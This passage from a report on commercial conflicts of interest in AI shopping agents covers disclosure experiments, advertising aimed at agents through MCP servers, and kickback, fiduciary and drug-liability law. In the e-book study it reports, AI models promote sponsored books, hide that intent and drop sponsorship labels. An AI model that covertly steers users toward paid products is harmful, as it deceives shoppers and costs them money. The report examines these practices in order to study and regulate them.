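The advisers in those experiments couldn't avoid the conflict, while doctors can refuse lunches from drug companies. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested how much this matters. Advisers told a partner, who could see only a corner of a large grid, how many of its dots were filled in. When the researchers imposed a conflict on the advisers, disclosure backfired again, and their advice averaged 92 dots too high with disclosure, compared with 29 without it.

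Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers choose whether to be paid $5 for an accurate guess or $10 for a guess at least 100 dots too high.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average error in the advice | 62 dots too high | 8 dots too high |
| Partners who guessed correctly | 14% | 35% |

Here disclosure helped, mainly because advisers gave up the conflict of interest to avoid admitting it. In another experiment, with university alumni as advisers, the share who accepted the conflict fell by a similar amount, from 39% to 16%. These results fit the evidence from Massachusetts that disclosure changed doctors' behaviour before patients could see any data.

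Other researchers have found that disclosure works even when advisers can't refuse the conflict, if the advisers have reputations to protect or listeners can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to prove. The advisers often knew a range containing the right answer and gave advice outside it. A doctor who prescribes a heavily promoted drug can usually defend the choice, and may sincerely believe in it. Cain has an interest in defending his earlier results, but the objection seems right about doctors.

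It is weaker for AI agents because an operator can measure the bias by running requests with and without its commercial instructions. If regulators could see the results, they could punish bias without proving that anyone meant to mislead.

Competition may also help. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to maintain. They argue that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But concern for reputation can't do much to prevent overpayments that shoppers never notice.

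Operators, like doctors, can refuse a conflict of interest, so mandatory disclosure could lead some of them to turn down commissions. But it is much easier for a participant in an experiment to give up a few dollars than for a company to give up a source of revenue. The company's managers would probably weigh the commissions against the likely damage to its reputation. If shoppers read disclosures as rarely as patients do, much of that damage would have to come from journalists, researchers and competitors.

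### Labels on an AI's sales talk

People who shop with an AI assistant may also ignore its disclosures. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an AI tried to persuade human shoppers, unlike in the tests where listings influence an agent. Of the people who used an AI that promoted sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search engine. A third group used an AI that put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8% of them chose a sponsored one. Nearly all of the difference between the first two groups therefore came from the persuasion rather than from talking to an assistant.

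Salvi and colleagues then warned participants that the chatbot would promote some of the products, and labeled those books "Sponsored". They gave another group an AI instructed to promote the books and hide that it was doing so.

| What the AI did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Promoted them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
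| Promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The average score was only 35.1%, even with labels on the screen. Some participants may have seen the labels without connecting them to what the AI was saying.

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply a margin of error of about seven points, so the true effect could be anything from a very small increase to a reduction of about 12 points. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which slightly weakens the comparison. Even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the AI's influence in place.

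The models hardly changed their tactics when the sponsored books carried labels. They still praised those books, wrote much more about them, and added caveats to the others. They showed little sign of the extra exaggeration that disclosure produced in human advisers, although they occasionally presented sponsorship as evidence of quality. Only the sponsored books had labels, but the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice were the caveats and flat descriptions that the models gave to the other books.

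Hiding the intent made the AI less persuasive, because it had to tone down its sales talk. But people still chose sponsored books far more often than with placement alone, and few noticed. An operator that feared discovery might accept being less persuasive.

Learning the full story after choosing had a small effect. The share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points in all three groups that had faced persuasion. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the later explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

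### Advertisements that only the agent reads

Agents increasingly get their information from tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside programs. A shopping agent might request a list of cabin suitcases from an MCP server, the program that provides the tools, and the list might include paid items. The shopper sees only what the agent writes afterwards, so a label on those items can't help the shopper unless the agent passes it on.

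In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues made the first large survey of advertising aimed at AI agents (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). They contacted 332,130 server addresses, and 101,363 responded without requiring a login. Of these open servers, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising in their descriptions or answers, and 226 returned advertisements when the researchers queried them.

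Advertising to agents is still rare, but 0.57% is probably an underestimate. Nearly 160,000 servers required credentials, and the researchers tested the rest with only a few queries. The figure also counts every server equally. If one of the 579 is a popular shopping tool, it could influence more purchases than thousands of servers that hardly anyone uses.

The researchers checked 6,499 advertisements from the 226 servers for five kinds of disclosure:

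| What the advertisement includes | Share of advertisements |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| The reason for its selection | 5.5% |

More than two fifths had none of these. Nearly two thirds (64.9%) of the links also hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the server owner's site. An agent would have to open the link to learn which shop it led to.

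Not all of the unlabeled advertisements are paid placements. Most of those that the researchers could trace to a server's owner were affiliate links, which earn the owner a commission. The owner might have listed the same products in the same order without the commission, but the agent would still benefit from knowing about it.

For many tools, the servers returned substantially different advertisements when a query was about buying something related to a topic rather than about the topic itself, but the labelling stayed the same. The technology that selects an advertisement could presumably also generate an explanation of why it was selected, which European law requires in some settings.

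### Rules that assume a human reader

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, requires clear and conspicuous disclosure of advertising. Its endorsement guides extend this requirement to people paid to recommend products. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users when something is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, and why they are seeing it. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that these rules assume the user sees the label next to the advertisement.

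An MCP server could correctly label a suitcase as sponsored without the shopper ever finding out, because the label reaches the model as text that the model can repeat, reword or drop. Models instructed to favour sponsors often leave out the sponsorship, and even a model without such instructions might cut the label from a short answer. It is then unclear whether the server's owner, who labelled the suitcase, or the operator, whose model removed the label, has failed to disclose the sponsorship.

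Operators can avoid the problem for their own advertisements by keeping them away from the model. ChatGPT displays its advertisements below the answer, separate from the generated text. But this doesn't help with paid items that arrive inside a tool's results, because the model uses them to write the answer.

Software can't easily filter those items out either. EasyList, a widely used ad-blocking list, matched only 4.5% of the links in the survey. Many of the others led to the server owner's site or an ordinary shop, so blocking them would also have blocked legitimate content.

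Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard annotation for each paid item. It would travel in the structured part of the tool's result, where software can read each field separately. For suitcase B, it might contain:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sponsored | Yes |
| Advertiser | Suitcase B's maker |
| Reason for selection | The query mentioned cabin suitcases |
| Commercial relationship | The tool's owner earns 5% of the sale |
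| Link destination | The maker's own shop |

The app where the person uses the agent could then show these fields beside the suitcase, regardless of what the model wrote. The standard would have to apply to every server, because about half of the servers that returned advertisements inserted the advertisements themselves. A rule for advertising networks alone would miss most of them.

Displaying the annotation would supply the missing label, but the label might still have little effect. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study could see their labels. If an agent buys without asking the user, there may be no screen on which to show the annotation.

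The annotation might be more useful to the agent than to the shopper. Most doctors say they would discount findings from a source with a conflict of interest, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, but it is hard for a person to know how much to discount or to do so consistently. An agent could follow a fixed rule, such as recommending a sponsored item only if it beats every unsponsored one on the shopper's criteria. Without such a rule, models slightly penalise items tagged "Sponsored", but this is a poor substitute because the size of the penalty is unrelated to the payment.

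Even a small penalty gives tool owners a reason not to label, and an owner who hides link destinations may not fill in the fields honestly. Auditors could catch some of this by comparing an owner's declarations with its links, since many affiliate links contain a visible code. But a privately arranged commission would not show up in the links.

### A payments register for operators

Researchers have benefited most from disclosure in medicine, and patients least. CMS counts 786 medical journal articles about Open Payments over ten years. The studies that linked inexpensive meals to prescribing depended on Open Payments records. Disclosure also seems to deter some doctors from accepting payments. A public register of payments to the operators of AI agents could bring both benefits, even if few shoppers ever looked at it.

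The details of a disclosure scheme would matter. The European drug industry's own scheme leaves out food and drink, as Kanter and colleagues note, and lets doctors in some countries refuse to be named. A researcher relying on it could not have studied the effect of lunches.

In medicine, the companies that make the payments do the reporting, which is sensible when fewer than 2,000 companies pay about a million people. With AI agents, a few operators could take money from millions of sellers, so the operators should report. For each arrangement, they would need to record:

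- the seller, the products and the dates
- the form of payment, including discounts and ownership stakes as well as commissions, fees and advertising
- the rate as well as the total
- any change to the agent's instructions, ranking rules, questions or list of shops that favours the seller
- how often the agent recommended the seller's products each week, and which version of the model it was using.

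Open Payments has nothing like the last two items. Researchers could do without them because Medicare separately records what doctors prescribe, but no public record exists of what AI agents recommend. Without one, a register would show how much an operator received but almost nothing about how the money affected its agents' recommendations. Disclosing the results of the operator's own tests for bias would be better still.

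A reporting threshold like the $13.82 one for doctors would miss a lot of payments. The $6 commission that tipped the choice between two suitcases is less than half that amount, and an operator might earn it a million times. The register should add up each seller's payments instead of exempting small ones. It should also appear more than once a year, since an operator may replace its model long before a yearly report comes out.

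Payments to tool owners are harder to cover because there are so many owners and some are tiny. The annotation on each item is probably more practical for them, with the register reserved for large operators.

Publishing the full records could backfire, because sellers who see their rivals' commission rates might offer higher ones. Drug companies appear to have used Open Payments in a similar way, to decide which doctors to pay. One solution is to publish only each operator's total income from sellers and the range of its rates, and to give regulators and approved researchers the full records.

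## Bans on paying the intermediary

A ban tries to stop payments to the intermediary, while a register allows them and depends on someone reacting to them. Most bans cover a single trade, such as medicine or investment advice. Older judge-made law covers any intermediary who owes loyalty to the principal, but it is unclear whether that includes the operator of a purchasing agent.

### The Anti-Kickback Statute

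The main American ban is the Anti-Kickback Statute, a federal criminal law. It forbids anyone to offer, pay, request or accept "remuneration" for business that Medicare or another federal health programme pays for. Remuneration can be almost anything of value. JD Supra describes cases ranging from extravagant holidays for doctors to direct payments for sales representatives.

A lunch can therefore be a kickback, but only if the company "knowingly and willfully" paid for business, a requirement Congress added in 1980, according to Law360 (2023). Some courts have held that a payment is illegal if even one of its purposes was to win business. In those courts, a company that pays a doctor for a genuine lecture can break the law if it also wanted prescriptions in return. Proving what a company wanted from a $13 lunch is much harder, which helps explain why such lunches are still common.

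A ban this broad would catch ordinary salaries and rents, so regulators have written "safe harbours", which protect a payment from prosecution if it meets certain conditions. A doctor's consulting fee, for example, must match the market value of the work and must not depend on how much business the doctor generates. Santiago and Rasmussen (2026) warn that a fair price alone doesn't protect a payment. The volume condition would be a problem for most purchasing agents, because a commission on completed sales depends on volume.

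Offenders face up to ten years in prison, fines of up to $100,000 and exclusion from Medicare, according to the law firm Day Pitney. For a large company, the bigger threat is usually the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times what it paid on a false bill, plus penalties. A bill that results from a kickback counts as false. Suppose a company pays a doctor $3,000 and Medicare spends $50,000 on the resulting prescriptions. The company could owe $150,000 before penalties, so its risk grows with its sales and not just with the size of the bribe. Whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep a share of the money. Kevin McAnaney, a former senior health official, told Law360 that the turning point for the statute came around 2000, when the government began enforcing it this way.

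Novartis paid $678 million in 2020 to settle a case over its payments to doctors for speaking about its heart and diabetes drugs. Prosecutors said that many of the speaking events were social dinners at expensive restaurants with little discussion of the drugs, and that some never took place. Oswald Bilotta, a former sales representative, brought the case as a whistleblower.

American appeals courts have disagreed about how closely a bill must be linked to the kickback. By 2025, several required proof that the bill would not have included the drug without the payment, while another required only some link between the two. The stricter test in effect requires proof that the payment steered the choice of drug, which is very difficult to show when a doctor made the choice.

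### Gift bans and what they changed

Some states and hospitals ban gifts to doctors regardless of the giver's intent. Minnesota has capped a drug company's gifts to a doctor at $50 a year since the 1990s. Vermont banned most gifts, including meals, in 2009. Massachusetts restricted meals the same year but relaxed its rules in 2012. The University of California, Davis forbids its medical staff to accept even pens and mugs, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest*.

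The best evidence on hospital bans comes from Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*. They studied 19 academic medical centres that restricted visits by drug representatives. Using 16 million prescriptions from 2006 to 2012, they compared 2,126 doctors at these centres with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the restrictions.

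Before the restrictions, promoted drugs had an average share of 19.3% in their class. The restrictions were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, or nearly 9% of that share. Drugs without promotion gained 0.84 points. The doctors could still meet representatives elsewhere, so the full effect of promotion was probably larger than 9%. The study can't separate the effect of gifts from that of sales talk, because the policies often restricted both.

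Enforcement seems to have mattered. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that limited gifts, restricted representatives' access and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight other centres. Centres that chose strict rules may have had doctors who were more willing to change, but weak enforcement could easily make a ban useless. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* cites interviews with clinical researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, in which fewer than half of the researchers could describe their institution's policy.

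Gift bans may have a lasting effect on doctors who encounter them early. *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing of newly marketed psychotropic medications* (King, Essick and colleagues, 2013) studied 14 medical schools that had restricted gifts. It compared graduates from before and after each policy with graduates of similar schools without one. The sample had 8,602 doctors, according to *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*.

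The study covered prescriptions for three new psychiatric drugs. Doctors who had trained under a gift policy had 56% lower odds of choosing lisdexamfetamine over older stimulants, and 75% lower odds of choosing paliperidone over older antipsychotics. Their odds of choosing the antidepressant desvenlafaxine over older ones were higher, but the difference was not significant. The estimates are imprecise, and the reduction in odds for paliperidone could be anywhere from 15% to 93%.

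State bans appear to have had even larger effects. King and Bearman (2017), in *Gifts and influence*, found that new psychiatric drugs had market shares 39–83% lower in states with gift bans than in states without marketing rules. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 9% from hospitals. Part of the gap may arise because new drugs depend more on promotion than established ones. But only a few states had bans, and doctors there may have been slower to adopt new drugs even without them. None of these studies measured whether patients' health improved.

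### Banning commissions in finance

Since the end of 2012, British regulators have banned financial advisers from taking commission on the retail investments they recommend. The adviser charges the client instead. Mortgage and insurance brokers can still take commission, subject to rules on disclosure, conflicts of interest and suitability, according to the law firm HCR Law.

The ban made clients pay openly for something that had looked free, and many people went without advice. The government's *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016) reported that investors bought about 40% of retail investment products without advice in 2011–12, and about two thirds in 2014–15. Cheap online investment platforms were also growing in those years, so the ban probably doesn't explain the whole change. Some people who stopped getting advice may have lost little, since their adviser had been on commission.

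In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang studied US variable annuities, retirement products whose value depends on investments. Insurers typically paid brokers more to sell the worse annuities, which had higher expenses. In 2016 the Department of Labor moved to require brokers to put customers' interests first when advising on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%, and insurers made more low-expense ones available. The researchers estimate that investors were better off overall. A court struck the rule down in 2018 before it had fully taken effect, so much of this change happened in anticipation of it.

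Some American states already impose a similar duty on brokers through case law. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, found that this duty raised the risk-adjusted return on annuities by about a quarter of a percentage point, or $250 a year on $100,000. Both studies concern expensive products that people hold for years. A similar rule might help suitcase buyers less, because the commission and the potential loss are both small, although an operator would apply it to millions of purchases.

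### Secret commissions and the duty of loyalty

Investment rules don't cover purchases such as suitcases, but the law on secret commissions can apply to any product. In English civil law, a seller who gives money to someone they know is the buyer's agent, without telling the buyer, has paid a bribe. The buyer can recover the money from the seller as well as from the agent.

In a case from around 1900, Hovenden & Sons bought £28,000 worth of cigars and cigarettes from Millhoff on the advice of its own buyers. Millhoff had secretly paid those buyers 2.5% of each invoice, £700 in total. A jury decided that the prices had been fair and awarded damages of one farthing, a quarter of a penny. The Court of Appeal awarded Hovenden the full £700, assuming that Millhoff would have accepted £700 less if it had not paid the bribes. One judge wrote that courts must presume a bribe influenced the agent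 and allow no evidence to the contrary.

This presumption avoids the problem that has divided American courts. In 1875 another English judge had justified a strict approach by saying that a court could never find out what had really happened in such cases. With an AI agent, a court might be able to find out by repeating the request with and without the operator's commercial instructions. It would then need the presumption less, though it would have to trust the operator to keep the old instructions and model available for testing.

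### Why car dealers owed no loyalty

The law on secret commissions applies only if the intermediary is a *fiduciary*, someone who has undertaken to act for another person with "single-minded loyalty". A fiduciary can't profit from the role without that person's fully informed consent. The leading case is now the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025).

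The customers in the case had bought cars on credit through dealers, who arranged the loans and received commission from the lenders. The customers had been told little or nothing about the commission. The Court of Appeal found for them, relying partly on their vulnerability and their trust in the dealers, but the Supreme Court reversed most of that decision in August 2025.

Trustees, company directors, business partners and solicitors ordinarily owe a duty of loyalty. Agents who can make contracts for their principals often do too, depending on the terms of the relationship. Anyone else owes it only if they have undertaken, expressly or through their conduct, to put their own interests aside. Being trusted or giving advice isn't enough to create the duty. People trust plumbers, and a wine waiter can recommend a bottle without promising to ignore the restaurant's profits.

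The car dealers didn't meet this test. They were trying to sell cars at a profit throughout, and arranging a loan was an extra service to help complete the sale. They had no power to commit customers to a loan, because the customers signed the agreements themselves. Some dealers had said they would look for the most suitable loan, but the justices held that this was not a promise to act selflessly.

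Watts, a legal scholar, is sceptical of this reasoning. He points out that one dealer was simply passing on the terms of a lender to which it had an undisclosed contractual obligation. The judgment treats the loan as part of the dealer's own sale, but a customer who thought the dealer was comparing lenders would not have known that this obligation restricted the choice.

That dealer's customer, Marcus Johnson, still won on different grounds. Britain's Consumer Credit Act lets courts correct an unfair relationship between a lender and a borrower. Johnson's lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 25% of the loan and 55% of the total cost of the credit. The paperwork also falsely suggested that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when one lender had the right of first refusal. Johnson hadn't read the paperwork, but the justices doubted that the lender could reasonably have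 expected him to understand it in detail. They awarded him the commission plus interest.

Hopcraft has already made it harder to sue other intermediaries. Finch (2026), in *Gough Square Chambers’ consumer credit column*, discusses two February 2026 county court claims against mortgage brokers. In one, the claimants lost because they couldn't prove the broker had promised undivided loyalty, even though nobody had disclosed the commission. In the other, the judge said earlier decisions no longer showed that a credit broker was necessarily a fiduciary. Finch appeared in both cases, and his account favours the defendants' reading, but it follows the Supreme Court's test closely.

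### The compensation scheme

After the judgment, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, set up a compensation scheme for car loans made between 2007 and 2024. A customer qualifies only if the loan had at least one of three features: a commission that let the broker adjust the interest rate, a very high commission, or an undisclosed tie between the broker and a lender. The FCA (2026) estimated that 12.1 million agreements were eligible, with average compensation of £829. If 75% of those customers are paid, the total is:

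12.1 million × 0.75 × £829 ≈ £7.5 billion

Administration and other costs bring the lenders' bill to £9.1 billion.

Customers are still waiting for compensation. Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, challenged the scheme in court, and a tribunal suspended parts of it in July 2026. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors and asks Barclays to pause settlement*). In late November the FCA admitted that it had put some loans in the wrong category when calculating compensation, though it expected the average effect to be under £10 per agreement. It also asked Barclays to pause the settlements it was offering customers. If the scheme survives without an appeal, payments should begin in 2027. A revised scheme could delay them until 2028 or later (FCA, *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*).

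Similar delays could make it hard to regulate AI agents after the fact. Some of these loans date from 2007, and it is still unclear how much their borrowers will receive. An operator's records of what its agent recommended, and why, might not last nearly as long.

### Would an operator owe its users loyalty?

No court appears to have decided whether the operator of a purchasing agent is a fiduciary. Judging by the features that mattered for car dealers, the answer may depend on the kind of agent.

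| | Car dealer arranging a loan | Shop's own AI assistant | Independent agent that recommends | Independent agent that buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from selling the main product | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Choosing is the main service | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can commit the customer to a contract | No | Usually not | No | Sometimes |
| Duty of loyalty | No | Unlikely | Uncertain | Most likely |

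Amazon's Rufus is closest to the car dealer, because shoppers know Amazon wants to sell them something. An agent like Muse or a Dot is less like a dealer, since finding the product is most of what it offers. The Supreme Court said the outcome might be different for a service that only makes sense if the provider puts its own interests aside. A user could argue that an agent with permission to spend their money is such a service.

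The argument is stronger if the agent can buy without asking the user. When a user approves each purchase, as with ChatGPT Wallet, the operator can say that the user made the contract, just as the car buyers signed their own loans. That claim will be harder to defend once users approve only a monthly budget.

The operator's terms of service could still defeat the argument. The duty of loyalty depends heavily on what the parties agreed, and an operator can write that it acts for sellers as well as users. Courts have accepted similar arrangements, such as an estate agent representing several people who are selling competing houses.

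The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent. If the shopper is the user, the operator may look more like a tool supplier, which doesn't usually owe loyalty, than a company that agreed to act for the shopper. But the operator keeps control of a purchasing agent's instructions after the shopper starts using it, so the comparison with an ordinary tool is weak.

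If the operator owes the user loyalty, a line in its terms about possible commissions does not stop a commission from being secret, because a fiduciary has to disclose all the material facts and get the user's consent. The Supreme Court rejected the idea of a "half-secret" commission that carries milder consequences. But mentioning possible commissions makes the operator less likely to be a fiduciary, because it is evidence that the operator never promised to ignore its own interests.

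If a court did find a duty of loyalty, sellers could be liable too. Suppose suitcase B's seller secretly pays the operator $6 on each of a million sales, knowing that the operator acts for the buyers. The buyers could recover $6 million from the seller, even if the suitcase was worth what they paid. Individual buyers won't sue over $6, so the seller's risk depends on whether they can sue as a group.

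### Statutes that might already apply

The Anti-Kickback Statute covers payments to anyone, not just doctors, for recommending something that a federal health programme pays for. If an AI agent reorders a patient's diabetes test strips and the manufacturer pays the agent's operator for the recommendation, the operator could be breaking the law. Similarly, the commission ban still applies when a company uses an AI agent to give British users personal advice on investments.

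For suitcases, the nearest American statute may be the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936. One section forbids sellers of goods to pay a commission to an intermediary acting for the buyer. The $6 commission on suitcase B fits that description quite well. However, the law has an exception for "services rendered", and an operator could argue that the fee pays for its checkout. It could also argue that it acts for the seller. No case seems to apply this section to an AI shopping agent.

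Many American states also have laws against commercial bribery. New York makes it a crime to give someone's agent a benefit, without the principal's consent, to influence the agent's conduct. These laws raise the same question of whether the operator is an agent. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 may reach further, because it covers people whom others expect to act impartially or in good faith, even if they aren't fiduciaries. But a prosecutor would have to show that the payment was meant to make the operator perform its role improperly, which would be difficult if the operator had disclosed the commission in its published terms.

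Ordinary shopping has no equivalent of the commission ban in British investment advice. Existing law could apply to a hidden payment to an operator that had promised to be impartial, but probably not to an openly commercial one.

### Proposals for loyal agents

Legislators could settle the question by imposing a duty of loyalty on operators directly. Jack Balkin, a law professor, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe their users duties like those doctors and lawyers owe, because users depend on these companies and can't easily see what they do. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI assistants in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They call a system loyal to the extent that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible, and prioritise the user's interests.

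A duty of loyalty to the user could cover more than a ban on commissions. In Li's headphone experiment, a misleading question steered the user without any false statement. A commission ban would not stop an operator from asking such questions to promote its own products, but a duty of loyalty would. However, nobody knows in advance exactly what such a duty requires. An operator can easily check whether it has taken a commission, but it can't be sure that a judge will think it asked the right questions.

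Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, raise a deeper objection to Balkin's idea. A company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and these can conflict with a duty to users when the company earns its income from advertising or commissions. If courts interpret the duty to users loosely to avoid the conflict, it may change little and make companies look more trustworthy than they are. This is a good reason to attach specific prohibitions to any general duty. The objection is weaker for agents funded by subscriptions, because their operators can earn money without taking it from sellers.

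Operators will also object that a ban would end free services. With a hypothetical 5% commission, a user who places two $200 orders a month brings in $240 a year, the same as a $20 monthly subscription. Some people who would use a free agent won't pay that much, as happened with investment advice in Britain. But shoppers still pay for the commissions if sellers raise prices to cover them. Poorer users who buy little might still do better with the commission, because they would pay less towards the service than people who buy a lot.

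A narrower ban could preserve some of this income. In 2021 the FCA banned commissions that increased with the interest rate a car dealer chose, but not all car finance commissions. A regulator could similarly forbid sellers from paying operators different rates for competing products, or require a flat fee on every completed purchase. With a flat fee, the operator would gain nothing by recommending suitcase B over suitcase A, but it would have a reason to leave out shops that refuse to pay.

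An operator could also get around a ban through ownership. If it can't take 5% from a luggage company, it could buy the company and keep the whole profit. American kickback law covers such arrangements by treating investment returns as possible remuneration unless they meet set conditions, as Bricker Graydon's *Anti-Kickback Safe Harbors* (2021) shows. The British car finance scheme is more lenient about some ties. It exempts lenders with visible links to the manufacturer and dealer, such as a shared name, on the theory that customers could see the connection. That exception is now part of the court challenge. A similar exception would protect few shoppers who use an AI agent, because they may never see the brand names of the products the agent rejected.

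Preferred partnerships are even harder to regulate, because some have legitimate purposes. An operator may work with only fifty shops because connecting each one securely takes effort, or because those fifty offered it cheap computing power, exclusive data or a promise to advertise. A ban would have to cover payments in kind, as the Anti-Kickback Statute does, and a regulator would need access to the contracts. A simpler rule would let any shop that meets published technical and security standards join on the same terms. The operator could still choose its partners but could not sell partnerships.

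## Who is liable when a seller misleads the intermediary

A ban on paying the intermediary doesn't stop a seller from lying to it. When a seller lies directly to a buyer, the buyer can usually claim for the loss. The claim is more complicated when the seller lies to the buyer's doctor or AI agent, because the person who loses money may never have seen the lie. American courts have dealt with the medical version of this problem since the 1940s.

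### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Companies that sell dangerous products normally have to warn the people who use them. Under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, which most American states follow, a prescription drug company meets this duty by adequately warning the doctor, who decides whether the drug suits the patient and what the patient needs to know.

The term "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 case about chloroquine, which had damaged a patient's eyesight. The company lost because it hadn't adequately warned doctors. Arnold & Porter's *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2014) counts 23 states whose highest courts had adopted the doctrine. According to *Take Two of These*, when courts ask what a consumer would expect from a prescription drug, they treat the doctor as the consumer.

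The usual justification for the learned intermediary rule is that a doctor knows the patient and the company doesn't. *Current Applications & Limitations on the Learned Intermediary Rule* quotes *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), in which the judges called the doctor's choice "an individualized medical judgment". The company still lost, because no doctor had weighed the risks for a baby who caught polio after receiving a vaccine at a public clinic. The judges held that the company should have made sure a warning reached the parents.

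Some courts also require direct warnings for contraceptives. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court added an exception for drugs that companies advertise to patients, but Texas's highest court declined to do so in 2012. The American Law Institute considered such an exception for its 1998 summary of product liability law but left the question to the courts, according to Reed Smith (1998). In a 2007 opinion by Chief Justice Davis, West Virginia's highest court refused to adopt the doctrine at all, though the state's legislature imposed it in 2016.

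### When marketing drowns out the warning

The exception closest to the problem of AI agents is *overpromotion*, in which a company prints an accurate warning but then markets the drug so hard that doctors disregard it. The California Supreme Court has held that such a warning doesn't protect the company, according to Mondaq's overview of the doctrine.

The leading case is *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973). Parke-Davis sold Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that occasionally caused a fatal blood disorder, and its packaging carried a warning. A doctor prescribed it to a woman who didn't need such a dangerous drug, and she died. The company blamed the doctor's negligence. The court said the company could have foreseen that its marketing would lead even doctors who knew the danger to prescribe the drug unnecessarily, so the intermediary's mistake didn't excuse the seller that had encouraged it.

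The same reasoning could apply to a listing that gives accurate specifications but surrounds them with sales language. In the headphone experiment, GPT-4o was given the price and rating but still accepted a $17 higher price for a product with a best-seller claim. However, *Stevens* concerned a death, and courts may be much less willing to extend it to people who overpaid for headphones.

A patient usually has to show that the promotion influenced their own doctor. A shopper might find it easier to prove that promotion influenced an AI agent, because their lawyer could repeat the request without the sales language and see whether the agent chose differently.

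### What drug companies may tell doctors

Drug companies must also follow promotion rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require advertisements to strike a "fair balance" between a drug's benefits and its risks. The risks must be about as prominent and readable as the benefits, so a company can't put them in tiny print under a large picture of a happy patient.

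Prominence is harder to define for an AI agent than for a person, because an agent reads small print as easily as a headline. A regulator could instead test whether a stated drawback affects agents' choices as much as it should. Nobody has proposed a standard test, and the results would differ between models.

Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA hasn't approved, but companies generally may not promote those uses. This limit is less secure than it used to be for truthful promotion, though free speech law doesn't protect false claims. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned on free speech grounds the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative who had discussed unapproved uses of a sleep drug.

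Purdue's marketing of the opioid OxyContin is the best-known example of false claims to doctors. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to a federal crime and admitted that some employees had told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. It agreed to pay about $600 million, and three executives paid another $34.5 million. Of the company's payment, $160 million went to federal and state governments to settle claims over what their health programmes had spent, so the company had to compensate those who paid for the drug even though it had made the false claims to doctors.

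A payer can sometimes win a lawsuit without the government's help. Kaiser, a large health insurer, sued Pfizer for fraudulently promoting the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses. Pfizer argued that each doctor had decided independently. In 2013 an appeals court rejected this defence, accepted statistical evidence that the promotion had increased prescribing, and upheld an award of $142 million. But in 2010 another appeals court had blocked a class action over the antipsychotic Zyprexa, because doctors might have prescribed it for many different reasons.

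That objection is weaker when copies of one model read the same false sentence for thousands of shoppers. The shoppers' requests will differ, but the steering test described at the start of this report would estimate how many of the purchases the sentence caused.

### Could an AI agent be a learned intermediary?

Many airlines refuse to carry suitcases with lithium batteries that can't be removed. Suppose a seller puts a warning about such a battery in its product feed. The agent reads the warning but buys the suitcase anyway without mentioning the battery, and the user finds out at the airport. The seller could argue that it had warned an informed intermediary. This argument wouldn't excuse a false listing, because even a drug company has to tell the doctor the truth.

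No court appears to have decided whether the doctrine applies to an AI agent. An agent would probably satisfy the requirement of individual judgment at least partly, because it can compare a product with a detailed request and may know a great deal about its user. Wording and position influence the agent, but courts apply the doctrine to doctors even though meals and sales visits influence them.

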